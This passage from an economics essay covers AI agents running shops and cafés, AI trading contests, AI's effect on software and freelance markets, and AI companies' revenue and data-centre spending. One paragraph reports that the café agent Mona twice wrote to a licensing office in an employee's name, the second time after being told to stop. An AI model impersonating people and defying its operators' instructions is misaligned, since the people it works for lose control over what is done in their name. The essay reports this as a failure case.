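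The second phase used newer models and better tools, including a stock list that always showed what Claude had paid for each item. By the end, loss-making weeks had nearly disappeared, and the business had expanded to New York and London. One of the most effective changes was to make Claude look up costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Anthropic also added an AI manager, but it may have reduced profits, because it approved about eight requests for lenient treatment of customers for every one it refused.

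People still did a lot of the work. They stocked the shelves, delivered orders, checked purchases and rescued Claude from bad deals, such as a contract on the future price of onions that would have broken a 1958 American law. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) reports that its staff charged the agents for help with ordering and restocking, so the accounts may include some of the cost of this labour. But they are very unlikely to include the time that staff at Anthropic and Andon Labs spent redesigning the business whenever it went wrong.

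Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* that by June 2026 Lukas Petersson, chief executive of Andon Labs, doubted that people could run the vending business much better than an AI agent. Petersson sells this technology and gave no profit figures. He also said that agents do best in simple operations, and one of them struggled while he was making his case. When about 25 journalists sent it requests at the same time, it lost track of several orders, recorded purchases it hadn't made, and bought everything the night before the deadline. This is a serious weakness in a business meant to grow, because more customers mean more requests at once.

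Andon Labs gave an AI agent a harder job, running a café in Stockholm. The agent, called Mona and running on Google's Gemini, had a budget of $21,000 and managed everything except making and serving the coffee. It arranged electricity and internet, obtained a permit for outdoor seating and hired two baristas. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) reports sales of about $4,700 in the first two weeks. Mona also found unusual sources of income. A customer paid $952 for 300 coffees to give away, and a start-up paid $317 to have a pastry named after it for three months.

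But the café spent much more than it earned. According to Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026), it had made a little over $5,700 in sales by early May and had less than $5,000 of its budget left. Mona had bought 6,000 napkins, 3,000 rubber gloves and 120 eggs, though the kitchen had no stove, and had failed to order bread on time. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports one explanation from Andon Labs, that Mona lost track of old orders once they no longer fit in the text the model can consider at once. Newer models or a proper stock list might fix that. Some of the spending also went on setting up, so we can't tell from three weeks of figures whether the café could eventually have made a profit.

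Mona twice wrote to the alcohol licensing office in the name of an Andon Labs employee, the second time after being told to stop. PYMNTS reports that Andon Labs runs the café to find out how such agents fail and doesn't regard it as a commercial venture.

Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, came closest to the terms of Suleyman's test. Its AI agent, Luna, received $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. According to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. *When an AI Agent Opens a New Store* reports early revenue of only $2,000. In the same article, one of the founders said that Luna could do each task individually but might lack the strategic skill to make the whole shop profitable.

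### Why simulated shops earn more

Agents look far more capable in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, in which they run a simulated vending machine for a year. They start with $500 and pay $2 a day for the site. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra led the rankings with an average final balance of about $15,500, followed by Claude Opus 5 with $11,200. Astra multiplied its money 31-fold, or by an average of 33% a month. That is not very far below the 47% a month that Suleyman's test might need.

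The simulation gives the agent a ready supply of customers, which the real agents lacked. People already walk past the vending machine, and how much they buy depends on the price, the season and the weather. The agent doesn't have to invent a product, persuade strangers to trust a new website or prove that it isn't a bot. It does have to negotiate with suppliers, some of whom try to cheat it, and stay consistent over thousands of messages. Leading models are now fairly good at this. Project Vend, whose customers worked in the same building, was the real trial most like the simulation, and it was the one that became profitable.

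Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites Andon Labs' estimate that, even in the simulation, a strong human strategy would make about $63,000 in the year, four times Astra's result. The best score has been rising by about $820 for each month between model releases. At that rate it would take nearly five more years to reach $63,000, though Astra beat the previous leader by more than $4,000.

Neither figure is strong evidence about compounding, because a single machine can sell only a limited number of drinks a day. To keep growing at 33% a month, the agent would have to keep finding new sites.

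### Cases that made money

A few agents have made small profits in open markets. AI Digest, which runs public experiments with AI agents, had four of them compete to sell merchandise online in 2025. AI Digest's *I’m Gemini. I sold T-shirts. It was weirder than I expected* lists their profits:

| Model | Orders | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 24 | $126 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 8 | $68 |
| o3 | 8 | $39 |
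| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4 | $22 |

These were much weaker models than the ones that lost money in December 2026, but they had an easier task. Print-on-demand companies make each shirt only after a customer orders it, so the agents didn't have to buy stock. They also had an audience, because anyone can watch AI Digest's agents online, and some of the buyers were probably more interested in the experiment than in the shirts. The results still show that an agent can set up a shop and sell at a profit when it doesn't have to pay to attract customers.

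One chatbot's holdings passed $1 million on paper because cryptocurrency it had been given rose in value. In 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen gave $50,000 in bitcoin to Truth Terminal, a chatbot that posted strange jokes on the social network X. Later that year a stranger launched a cryptocurrency inspired by its posts, and people sent the chatbot some of the coins, which soon became very valuable. The chatbot's creator, Andy Ayrey, looked after the money. The coins later lost most of their value, and other AI businesses could hardly repeat the gain, since it depended on speculators enjoying a joke.

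Another approach is to buy a business that already has customers. *This Startup Wants to Buy a Company* (Gil, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the start-up Skyfall AI announced it would spend up to $1 million on a small software or online retail company and let its AI run much of it, including pricing, marketing and customer support. The AI would not have to find its first customers, the step at which most agents have failed. The trial would therefore be a better test of whether an AI can manage a company than of whether it can start one, since the AI would inherit a product that people already pay for.

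### Live trading contests

An AI that trades doesn't need to find customers, because an exchange nearly always has someone willing to take the other side of a trade. The best-known live contest is Alpha Arena, which the AI company Nof1 ran for about 17 days from mid-October to early November 2025. Nof1 gave six models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency derivatives and let them borrow to make larger bets.

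| Model | Return |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | +22% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | +5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −31% |
| Grok 4 | −45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −57% |
| GPT-5 | −63% |

Together the models lost 28% of their $60,000. Gemini made 238 trades and paid roughly $1,300 in fees, or 13% of its starting money, so fees explain a little under a quarter of its loss. xAI's Grok 4.20 won a second contest, which used American shares, with an average gain of about 12% in two weeks. All of these models are at least a year old, and current ones may trade better.

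Such contests are too short to distinguish skill from luck. If Qwen3 Max had kept up its pace for a year, it would have multiplied its money about 75-fold, which isn't a realistic expectation. If a trader could beat the market by an average of 10 percentage points a year, with yearly results typically varying by 20 points in either direction, it would take about 16 years of results to be 95% confident that the gains weren't luck. For 17 days of results to give the same confidence, the trader's average yearly advantage would have to be more than nine times the typical yearly variation.

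### Why trading profits stop compounding

The best long-term record belongs to the Medallion fund of Renaissance Technologies, an American firm whose computers choose the trades. Gregory Zuckerman's history of the firm, *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019), gives average returns of 66% a year before fees and 39% after fees from 1988 to 2018. $100,000 becomes $1 million in seven years at 39% a year, and in four and a half years at 66%. An AI would have to grow its money many times faster than Medallion did to pass Suleyman's test by trading.

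Medallion doesn't keep compounding, however, because Renaissance has held it at roughly $10 billion for years and pays out the profits to its investors, nearly all of whom are current or former employees. At 39% a year, $10 billion left in the fund would grow to more than $7 trillion in 20 years, which the owners evidently don't believe is possible. Renaissance also runs much larger funds for outsiders, using different strategies. In 2020 the biggest of them lost about a fifth of its value while Medallion gained 76%.

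Large orders move prices, and this limits how much money a strategy can use. Traders often estimate the effect with this rule:

price move = typical daily price change × √(order size / the day's trading volume)

Suppose investors trade $100 million worth of a company's shares each day, and the price typically changes by 2% a day. An AI correctly predicts that the shares will rise by 0.5%. Its buying pushes up the price it pays, as this table shows.

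| Order size | Extra price paid | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 0.02% | $48 |
| $100,000 | 0.06% | $437 |
| $1 million | 0.20% | $3,000 |
| $2.8 million | 0.33% | $4,600 |
| $6.25 million | 0.50% | $0 |
| $10 million | 0.63% | −$13,000 |

The prediction is equally good in every row. With $10,000, the AI keeps nearly all of the expected 0.5% gain. Profit is highest when it trades about $2.8 million, where its own effect on the price removes two thirds of the expected gain, and trading more than that reduces the profit.

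The AI can spread its money over thousands of shares and many days, as Medallion does, but it needs thousands of good predictions, and other traders are looking for the same ones. In a 2016 study, David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff found that profits from 97 published methods of predicting share returns were 58% lower after publication. They attribute up to 26 percentage points of that fall to methods that had partly fitted chance patterns in the original data, and the rest to investors who read the research and copied the methods.

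Copying may be an even bigger problem for AI traders. Anyone can rent the leading models, and many copies of the same model, given the same data, will tend to make the same trades. A firm with the best model could keep its advantage for a while by using it in secret. But if it ran more copies in the same markets, they would mostly compete with one another.

A fund held at $10 billion that earned 66% a year would make its owners $6.6 billion a year before fees. To compound that money, they would have to invest it elsewhere.

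## What cheaper production has done to software and freelance markets

When AI lets all sellers of digital goods produce more, they collectively push down their own prices, much as a trader who places a large order moves the price against themselves. How far prices can fall depends on the cost of production, and the AI's part of that cost is dropping quickly. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate for Epoch AI that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year, which means it halves roughly every three months.

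Researchers looked for the cheapest way to reach each score on five tests of mathematics, science and games such as chess, at different dates. In January 2025, getting 75% of the answers right on an exam of PhD-level science questions cost about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost $0.0004 a question. The price of reaching a new level of performance falls about 75-fold a year at first and 4.7-fold a year after two years, possibly because companies can charge extra for a new ability only until competitors catch up.

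The true fall in price may be smaller. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts it at 5- to 10-fold a year. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* notes that small models trained to imitate larger ones do especially well on benchmarks, so some of the apparent saving may not carry over to other work. Nils Lehr, in a reader comment on Roodman and Bye's article, objects that investors are subsidizing part of the fall, because AI companies sell at a loss. A finished job also gets cheaper more slowly than a test answer, because people still have to check the work.

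### When lower prices bring in less money

What a price cut does to revenue depends on the price elasticity of demand, which is the percentage rise in the quantity bought when the price falls by 1%. If the elasticity is the same at every price, then:

new revenue / old revenue = (new price / old price)^(1 − elasticity)

This table shows what happens when the price falls by 90%.

| Elasticity | Quantity sold | Revenue |
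|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 times as much | 0.32 times as much |
| 1 | 10 times as much | Unchanged |
| 1.5 | 32 times as much | 3.2 times as much |

A small company needs one tax return a year however cheap tax returns become, so its demand is probably inelastic. Many companies want a lot of software they can't afford, so demand for programming may be elastic, at least for a while. People have only so many hours to play games or watch videos, which limits demand for entertainment even when it is free.

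A single business faces more elastic demand than its whole market, because it can take customers from competitors by charging less. But this works only until they charge less too. Suppose an agency sells product videos for $100 each, and making one costs $80. AI then cuts the cost to $8. While the price stays at $100, the agency's profit per video rises from $20 to $92. Once its rivals have the same tools and the price falls to $10, the profit per video is $2, and the agency has to sell ten times as many videos as it did before AI to earn the same total profit.

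According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best freely downloadable models that run on a consumer graphics card trailed the leading models by a year or less. A business whose only advantage is a particular level of AI ability can expect to lose it within about a year, because rivals can get equally capable models by then.

### Twice as many code contributions at one company

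Programmers' own impressions are a poor guide to how much AI helps them. Quartz (2026) describes an earlier METR trial in which developers believed AI had made them 20% faster, when they had taken 19% longer. Two newer studies use records of what developers produced.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told its engineers to double their output with AI within a year. The company measured output by the number of pull requests, which are batches of proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before adding them to the product. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis.

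He and colleagues attribute only part of the increase to AI. They compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use had stayed the same. This method gave a gain of about 46%. Two other methods, which compare each developer only with people who had not yet started, gave gains of 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues think those methods understate a gain that grows with use. Heavy users roughly tripled their output and light users gained nothing, although productive developers may simply use AI more.

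The extra pull requests seem to contain substantive work. The typical pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and more of them added features or fixed bugs. The gain in pull requests was 44% in repositories created since 2022 but about 12% in older ones, so a new AI business with no old code to maintain might benefit more than an established competitor.

Review became the bottleneck. The company's total pull requests tripled while its number of reviewers grew by half. The share of changes that people reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer commented fell from 39% to 21%. AI reviewers filled the gap, covering 84% of changes. Developers didn't have to reverse more changes than before, which is encouraging, but that measure would miss slower damage, such as code that nobody at the company understands.

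Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending on Claude Code, the company's main AI tool, rose from $42 to $856 per developer. The later figure is about $19 per pull request, more than ten times as much as at the start. The price of any given level of AI performance was falling, but the developers were using far more AI, and better AI. If a developer costs their employer $12,500 a month, $856 adds about 7%, so even the smallest of the estimated gains would pay for it if customers wanted the extra code. The researchers have no data on whether customers did.

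### From code to apps that people use

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) track the gain much closer to the customer in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, using internal Microsoft records to see when each adopted AI tools. Microsoft owns GitHub and sells one of those tools, but two university programmes, at Wharton and in Chicago, partly funded the study. The economists matched each new AI user with someone similarly active in the same week a year earlier, because by the time of the study many apparent non-users were probably using AI privately.

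They distinguish three generations of tools: autocomplete that suggests code as the developer types, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that complete an assigned task alone. The table shows the combined effect of adopting all three.

| What developers produced | Multiple of output without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of related changes) | 2.8 |
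| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (finished versions for users) | 1.3 |

Lines of code probably exaggerate the initial gain, since an AI may write a longer program than the job needs. But even commits rose by 180%, while releases rose by only 30%. Between writing code and releasing it, people have to review the work, decide what belongs in the product and prepare it for launch, and AI has sped up those steps much less.

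Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces at one stage and the human effort needed at the next, even lower than the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti prefer for tasks across the economy. With the same weak-link formula, if written code accounted for half the cost of the next stage, unlimited free code would raise that stage's output by only 26%. The estimate applies to the tools of 2022 to 2026. An agent that could also test and launch a product would remove some of the stages.

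The 30% gain does not reach consumers. Demirer and colleagues collected monthly data from the Apple App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge, a site for free software. Since mid-2025, the number of new apps has risen sharply on the Apple and Chrome stores, less on Google Play and hardly at all on SourceForge. Yet total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by ratings or downloads, has not risen on any of the four. If a store receives 30% more new apps and total use stays the same, the average new app gets 23% fewer users. A growing share of new apps never reaches even a modest audience.

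It isn't clear whether the extra apps are low quality or people just haven't found them. An AI business could build better products or spend more on marketing, but marketing would raise its costs. Delay may also explain part of the gap. Quartz notes that agents able to work alone became widely available only in mid-2025, and that code can take weeks or months to ship.

The study also leaves out software that companies write for their own use, which could be where AI has helped most. A wholesaler that uses AI to build its own stock-control program saves money without adding to app downloads. If it used to buy such a program, the software industry's revenue might fall.

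### Freelance work on Upwork

AI can affect freelance markets faster than ordinary employment, because a client who no longer needs help can stop posting jobs. TheWrap's *Study Finds ChatGPT Drives Down Freelance Work, Pay* describes an early study of 92,547 writers on Upwork. In the first few months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the number of writing jobs fell by 2% and writers' monthly earnings fell by 5.2%, so they earned about 3% less per job. Losses were largest among the most experienced writers.

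Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, cover a much longer period, using the profiles of 49,610 Upwork freelancers and records of 2.26 million contracts between January 2021 and March 2026. They rated each type of work with Eloundou and colleagues' exposure scores. Photography, for example, scores 0.02, while legal translation scores 0.80, the highest in the sample. After ChatGPT's release, contracts in the most exposed type of work fell by about 7.0% compared with work that AI doesn't affect. In the last four quarters the gap was 9.6%, so the market was still adjusting after three years.

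They also examined what clients look for by building a statistical model for each quarter that used freelancers' profiles and hourly rates to predict how many contracts they would win. They then calculated how much each factor contributed to the prediction. In the most exposed work, the contribution of skills, credentials and reputation fell by 7.8%, while that of price rose by 1.1%. Clients also shifted towards cheaper freelancers. This fits the idea that AI makes different people's work more alike, which gives clients less reason to pay for experience. A new AI business without a record of past jobs might find it easier to get hired in such a market, but it would have to compete mainly on price.

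The 7% is approximate and could be too high or too low. Siddiq and Zhang saw only the profiles that still existed in March 2026, so they missed freelancers who had lost so much work that they closed their accounts. They also included only people who had won a contract in 2022, so any work that went to newcomers would look as though it had disappeared. And they counted contracts, which are a poor measure of income when prices are changing.

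Raw counts of job postings show much larger falls. The Chinese business site Huxiu (2026) cites the data firm Vollna, which found that postings on Upwork fell by 32% for writing and 20% for translation. But postings fell in 11 of the 12 main categories, so something other than AI may explain part of the decline. The types of jobs that disappeared are better evidence of AI's role. In early 2026 Upwork's managers told investors that AI was hurting contracts worth $500 or less. In the first half of the year, entry-level jobs fell by 29.3%, compared with 19.1% for the whole market.

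OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, published with Upwork in November 2026, is more optimistic. It describes demand shifting towards projects that have larger budgets, combine several skills and involve AI. Both companies benefit from that conclusion, since OpenAI sells AI and Upwork runs the marketplace. Makhana Mornings' *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026) gives the main figures, which run to April 2026. Fixed-price budgets were about 52% higher for AI-related jobs than for other jobs in the same line of work and the same month. But the hourly rates clients offered were only 1.5% higher, and hourly contracts involved 41% more hours in their first 90 days. The budgets and hours come from different contracts, so we can't simply divide one by the other, but most of the extra money seems to pay for extra work.

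Pay for AI work has also been falling as more people offer it. Huxiu reports that in the first quarter of 2026, Upwork had 90% more contracts for generative AI and creative production than a year earlier, while the average contract paid 13% less. This is consistent with the 52% figure, because AI-related jobs can pay more than other jobs and still pay less than they did a year earlier. Total spending on these contracts rose by about 65%, as it would if demand were elastic. However, clients were also discovering new uses for AI during that year and would probably have bought more even at the old price.

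### Books and pictures

Demirer and colleagues cite a study by Imke Reimers and Joel Waldfogel that found language models tripled the number of new books released on Amazon between 2022 and 2025, while average quality declined. Someone who reads ten books a year is unlikely to read thirty because three times as many came out. If readers bought the same number of new books as before, the average new title would sell a third as many copies. An AI business can publish an extra book for almost nothing, so it might still profit from a title that sells a dozen copies, but an author who spent a year writing a book could not.

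AI has taken business from existing sellers of stock images. Demirer and colleagues mention research by Samuel Goldberg and Tai Lam on one marketplace where supply grew greatly and established sellers lost business. Part of the new suppliers' income is therefore a transfer from those sellers.

### Who keeps the gains

Buyers gain most reliably from cheaper production. A shop owner who used to pay a designer $200 for a poster and now makes an acceptable one with a chatbot saves nearly all of the $200, and the designer loses that income.

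Sellers who adopt AI early can do very well, but probably for months rather than years unless they have something rivals can't copy, such as a trusted name or responsibility for a complicated result. Huxiu describes an experienced marketing consultant who used AI to serve twice as many clients and raised their hourly rate by 20%. One success story is weak evidence, but it fits Upwork's report that AI is hurting small contracts.

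The owners of app stores, search engines and online bookshops are in a stronger position because they control what customers see first. They can charge more for advertising when more sellers compete for the same attention, even though use of new apps hasn't grown. In Andon Labs' trial, for instance, every sale came through Google Ads.

Suppliers of computing power get paid whether or not anyone uses what the AI makes. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, and that its computing bill is growing about fourfold a year. Some of that money comes from investors, and they will keep providing it only if AI developers' customers eventually earn or save enough to cover the spending. Earlier owners of computers never received more than a few per cent of business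 income for long, even as computers spread to every office.

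## AI company revenue, investment and the national accounts

AI income is easiest to measure at the companies that sell the models. OpenAI and Anthropic together took in about $27 billion from July to September 2026, equal to roughly 0.3% of American GDP in that quarter. Their value added was smaller, because they paid much of that money to other firms for computing. Many of their customers are outside the United States.

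### Two revenue histories

In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Friar (2026), reports that the company's annualised revenue rose from $2 billion in 2023 to more than $20 billion in 2025. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, puts the figure at $36 million for 2021 and $40 billion for July 2026.

Anthropic's revenue was smaller for longer and then grew faster. Its reported run-rate revenue rose from about $1 billion at the start of 2025 (AllMind, *Anthropic IPO Preview*) to $4 billion that July (The Next Web, *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO, potentially beating OpenAI to Wall Street*). It reached $47 billion in May 2026, according to company announcements collected by Willison (2026), and $81 billion by October 31 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*, 2026).

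| Company | Date | Annualised revenue | Doubling time since previous date, in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2021 | $36 million | |
| | 2022 | $200 million | 4.9 |
| | 2023 | $2 billion | 3.6 |
| | 2024 | $6 billion | 7.6 |
| | 2025 | $20 billion | 6.9 |
| | July 2026 | $40 billion | 6.5 |
| | End of September 2026 | $50 billion | 7.8 |
| | End of November 2026 | $50 billion | No growth |
| Anthropic | Start of 2025 | $1 billion | |
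| | July 2025 | $4 billion | 3.3 |
| | End of 2025 | $9 billion | 4.7 |
| | 6 April 2026 | $30 billion | 1.8 |
| | May 2026 | $47 billion | 2.0 |
| | 31 October 2026 | $81 billion | 7.0 |

The doubling times are approximate because they assume that OpenAI's yearly figures refer to December and that undated monthly figures refer to the middle of the month. If Anthropic's revenue had kept growing at its spring 2026 pace, it would have overtaken American GDP around the end of 2027, so its growth had to slow.

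OpenAI's annualised revenue was about the same at the end of November as two months earlier, and 20% below the company's own expectations, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). The report attributes this partly to the poor reception of OpenAI's newest model. Anthropic has also won many business customers, and Google and Amazon have released models that early users like. OpenAI says it is growing rapidly and that its annualised revenue from businesses doubled in the third quarter. The reported stall shows how quickly customers can stop increasing their spending when a rival's model is as good, though two months is too short to show that demand has run out.

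### Annualised and booked revenue

Booked revenue is what a company has earned and recorded over a past period. Anthropic booked $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $11.6 billion in the previous three months and only $1.4 billion in the same quarter of 2025, according to its filing with the US securities regulator, as reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Sacra's breakdown of sales by customer size implies about $35 billion for the 12 months to September. A month later, the company's annualised revenue was $81 billion. Both figures can be right, because annualised revenue scales up the most recent weeks' sales to a full year, and sales had grown rapidly over the year. If growth had stopped then, Anthropic would book about $20 billion in the fourth quarter and $53 billion for the whole of 2026.

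Anthropic calculates its annualised revenue by scaling up customers' usage charges from the latest 28 days and subscription charges from a month, so a burst of unusual spending can distort the figure. Willison repeats an account from the news site Axios of a firm that spent half a billion dollars in one month because it had not limited its employees' use of Claude. That spending would add $6 billion to annualised revenue.

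OpenAI uses a different method. It adds its income from current subscriptions to a projection of how much customers will use its products over a year, according to *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026). OpenAI declined to explain the calculation to Forlini.

Some critics, including the writer Ed Zitron, doubted the revenue figures Anthropic announced in the spring. Willison replied that lying to investors about revenue would be fraud. The company's booked revenue has since supported the announcements. It was $11.6 billion in the second quarter, equivalent to $46 billion a year, which is in line with annualized revenue passing $30 billion in early April and $47 billion in May.

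OpenAI is still private, so its booked figures come from leaks. Sacra puts its revenue at $5.7 billion for the first quarter of 2026 and $6.7 billion for the second. The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $10 billion, almost three times as much as a year earlier, and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. OpenAI therefore spent about $2.10 for every dollar of revenue, not counting the expenses that the adjusted loss excludes. Landymore puts the quarter's operating loss at $13.5 billion, which may include those expenses.

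The two companies also differ in how they count sales through partners. Suppose a customer pays a cloud company $100 to use an AI model, and the cloud company keeps $20. The developer can report revenue of $100 and a cost of $20 (gross reporting) or revenue of $80 (net reporting). Its profit is the same either way. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* notes that Anthropic's gross reporting makes it look larger than companies that report net.

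In September 2026 many news outlets reported that OpenAI had reached $70 billion in annualised revenue. Axios's *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (2026) later explained that someone had adjusted this figure upwards from $50 billion to count partner sales in full, as Anthropic does. Wheatley's *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower* (2026) reported that AI companies' shares fell sharply on the news, but OpenAI's sales had not changed. Counted Anthropic's way, they were still about $70 billion, which is much closer to Anthropic's $81 billion than the $50 billion figure suggests.

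### Earlier fast-growing companies

In April 2026 Jim VandeHei, the head of Axios, wrote that he couldn't find any company that had grown its revenue so quickly at such a size. Willison quotes him, and the annual reports of earlier companies mostly support his claim.

| Company | Growth in booked revenue | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Google | $1.5 billion in 2003 to $16.6 billion in 2007 | 14 months |
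| Facebook | $2.0 billion in 2010 to $17.9 billion in 2015 | 19 months |
| Nvidia | $27 billion in the year to January 2023 to $130 billion in the year to January 2025 | 11 months |
| Moderna | $0.8 billion in 2020 to $18.5 billion in 2021 | 2.7 months |
| OpenAI | Almost threefold between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026 | 8 months |
| Anthropic | $1.4 billion to $17.0 billion between the same quarters | 3.3 months |

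Moderna, which makes a COVID-19 vaccine, grew faster than Anthropic for a year, but it already had customers because governments had ordered the vaccine before it was approved. Its revenue barely grew in 2022 and fell to $6.8 billion in 2023, when most people no longer wanted another dose. Anthropic's revenue has passed Moderna's peak and kept growing, and its customers tend to buy more each year. Nvidia's growth is part of the same AI boom, because it sells the chips that AI companies use.

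### What the growth costs

Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the company's two main reasons for the loss. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on computing rented at short notice, which costs much more than computing ordered years ahead, and it recorded a $2.0 billion expense for matching its employees' charitable donations. Without the matching expense, it would have made an operating profit.

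Anthropic's net loss for the quarter was far larger, at $23.3 billion. Sacra finds that $21.9 billion of this came from changes in the value of notes that investors can convert into shares, and similar financing. As Anthropic becomes more valuable, it owes the holders of those notes more on paper, even though it hasn't paid them anything. The operating figures are therefore a better guide to whether selling AI is profitable. Anthropic's operating loss was $1.3 billion in the first nine months of 2026, compared with more than $8 billion in 2025. Almazora (2026) reports in *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* that the company was much smaller in 2025.

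Anthropic's revenue rose by $5.4 billion from the second quarter to the third because customers used Claude much more. The increase came despite price cuts and discounts, which reduced revenue by about $600 million.

Friar describes a similar pattern at OpenAI. Its computing capacity, measured by the electricity it needs, rose from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025. Revenue stayed close to $10 billion a year per gigawatt, even though the price of any given level of AI performance was falling steeply. Friar takes this as evidence that more computing would have brought in more revenue. That may be partly true, but a company with more customers also orders more computers, so the figures can't show which caused the other.

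Both companies are spending on the expectation of much higher sales. OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026, and a person familiar with its finances told Forlini that it has $130 billion, enough for almost three years at that rate. Anthropic's long-term commitments are nearly all for computing. *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026) reported in September that they came to $518 billion, and by November they had grown to $900.9 billion. About half of that is due by the end of 2030, an average of $106 billion a year, which is more than Anthropic's current annualised revenue. Some of the contracts require payment even if Anthropic doesn't use the computers.

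### The revenue needed to repay the investment

Much of the money for data centres comes from older and more profitable companies. Amazon plans to spend about $220 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). Together they plan to spend as much as $740 billion, 80% more than the roughly $410 billion that Tom's Hardware (2026) gives for 2025. These four companies and Oracle have future commitments of more than $3 trillion, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026). The commitments include leases of up to 30 years and some spending unrelated to AI. Alphabet and Meta are now spending more cash than their businesses bring in.

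How much revenue would repay one year of this spending depends largely on how long the chips last. If investors want a return of r a year on equipment that lasts n years, the equipment has to bring in this much each year:

yearly payment = cost × r / (1 − (1 + r)^(−n))

Suppose all $740 billion is spent on AI, with 60% going to chips and other computing equipment and 40% to buildings and power supplies that last 20 years. Suppose also that investors want a 10% annual return, and that electricity, staff and other running costs take 40% of revenue.

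| Life of the chips | Needed each year after running costs | Revenue needed each year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $213 billion | $356 billion |
| 5 years | $152 billion | $253 billion |
| 7 years | $126 billion | $210 billion |

OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualised revenue of about $131 billion in late 2026, around half the yearly income needed from that year's investment in chips and buildings if chips last five years. The large technology companies also earn money from AI by using it to sell advertising and improve their own products. But they invest again every year, and after five years of spending at the 2026 level, the chips and buildings would need to earn almost $1.3 trillion a year, roughly 1% of world output.

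Revenue could catch up if it keeps growing quickly. Starting from $131 billion, that would take just under two years if revenue doubled every seven months, and six and a half years if it doubled every two years. In the second case, most of the first chips would wear out before revenue caught up, and their owners would lose a lot of money. Customers could still benefit, since the buildings and power lines would remain.

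### Electricity, memory and chip packaging

Companies can't always expand faster by spending more, because data centres also need enough electricity. The International Energy Agency (IEA) projects that data centres will use about 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030 under governments' stated policies, up from about 485 in 2025, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). AI accounts for around three quarters of the increase. Planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland need far more power than their grids can deliver, so companies won't build all of them.

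OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts of capacity, running all the time, would use about 17 terawatt-hours a year. If that capacity kept tripling every year, it would reach 51 gigawatts in 2028 and use about 450 terawatt-hours a year, nearly as much as all the world's data centres used in 2025. Unless power supplies grow much faster than the IEA expects, AI companies will soon have to rely more on efficient chips and software, or on earning more per gigawatt.

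The IEA also reports shortages of power equipment, memory and chip packaging, the manufacturing step that joins processors and memory into one component. An AI chip needs very fast memory because it constantly reads the model's numbers while it works. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), a US Federal Reserve note, describes this memory as an increasingly binding constraint. The South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix make about 70% of the world's supply of the main type of computer memory. The high price Anthropic pays for computing at short notice is further evidence of scarcity.

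### How a data centre enters GDP

A data centre raises GDP while people are building it, before its computers have answered a single question. National accountants add up spending on final goods like this:

GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

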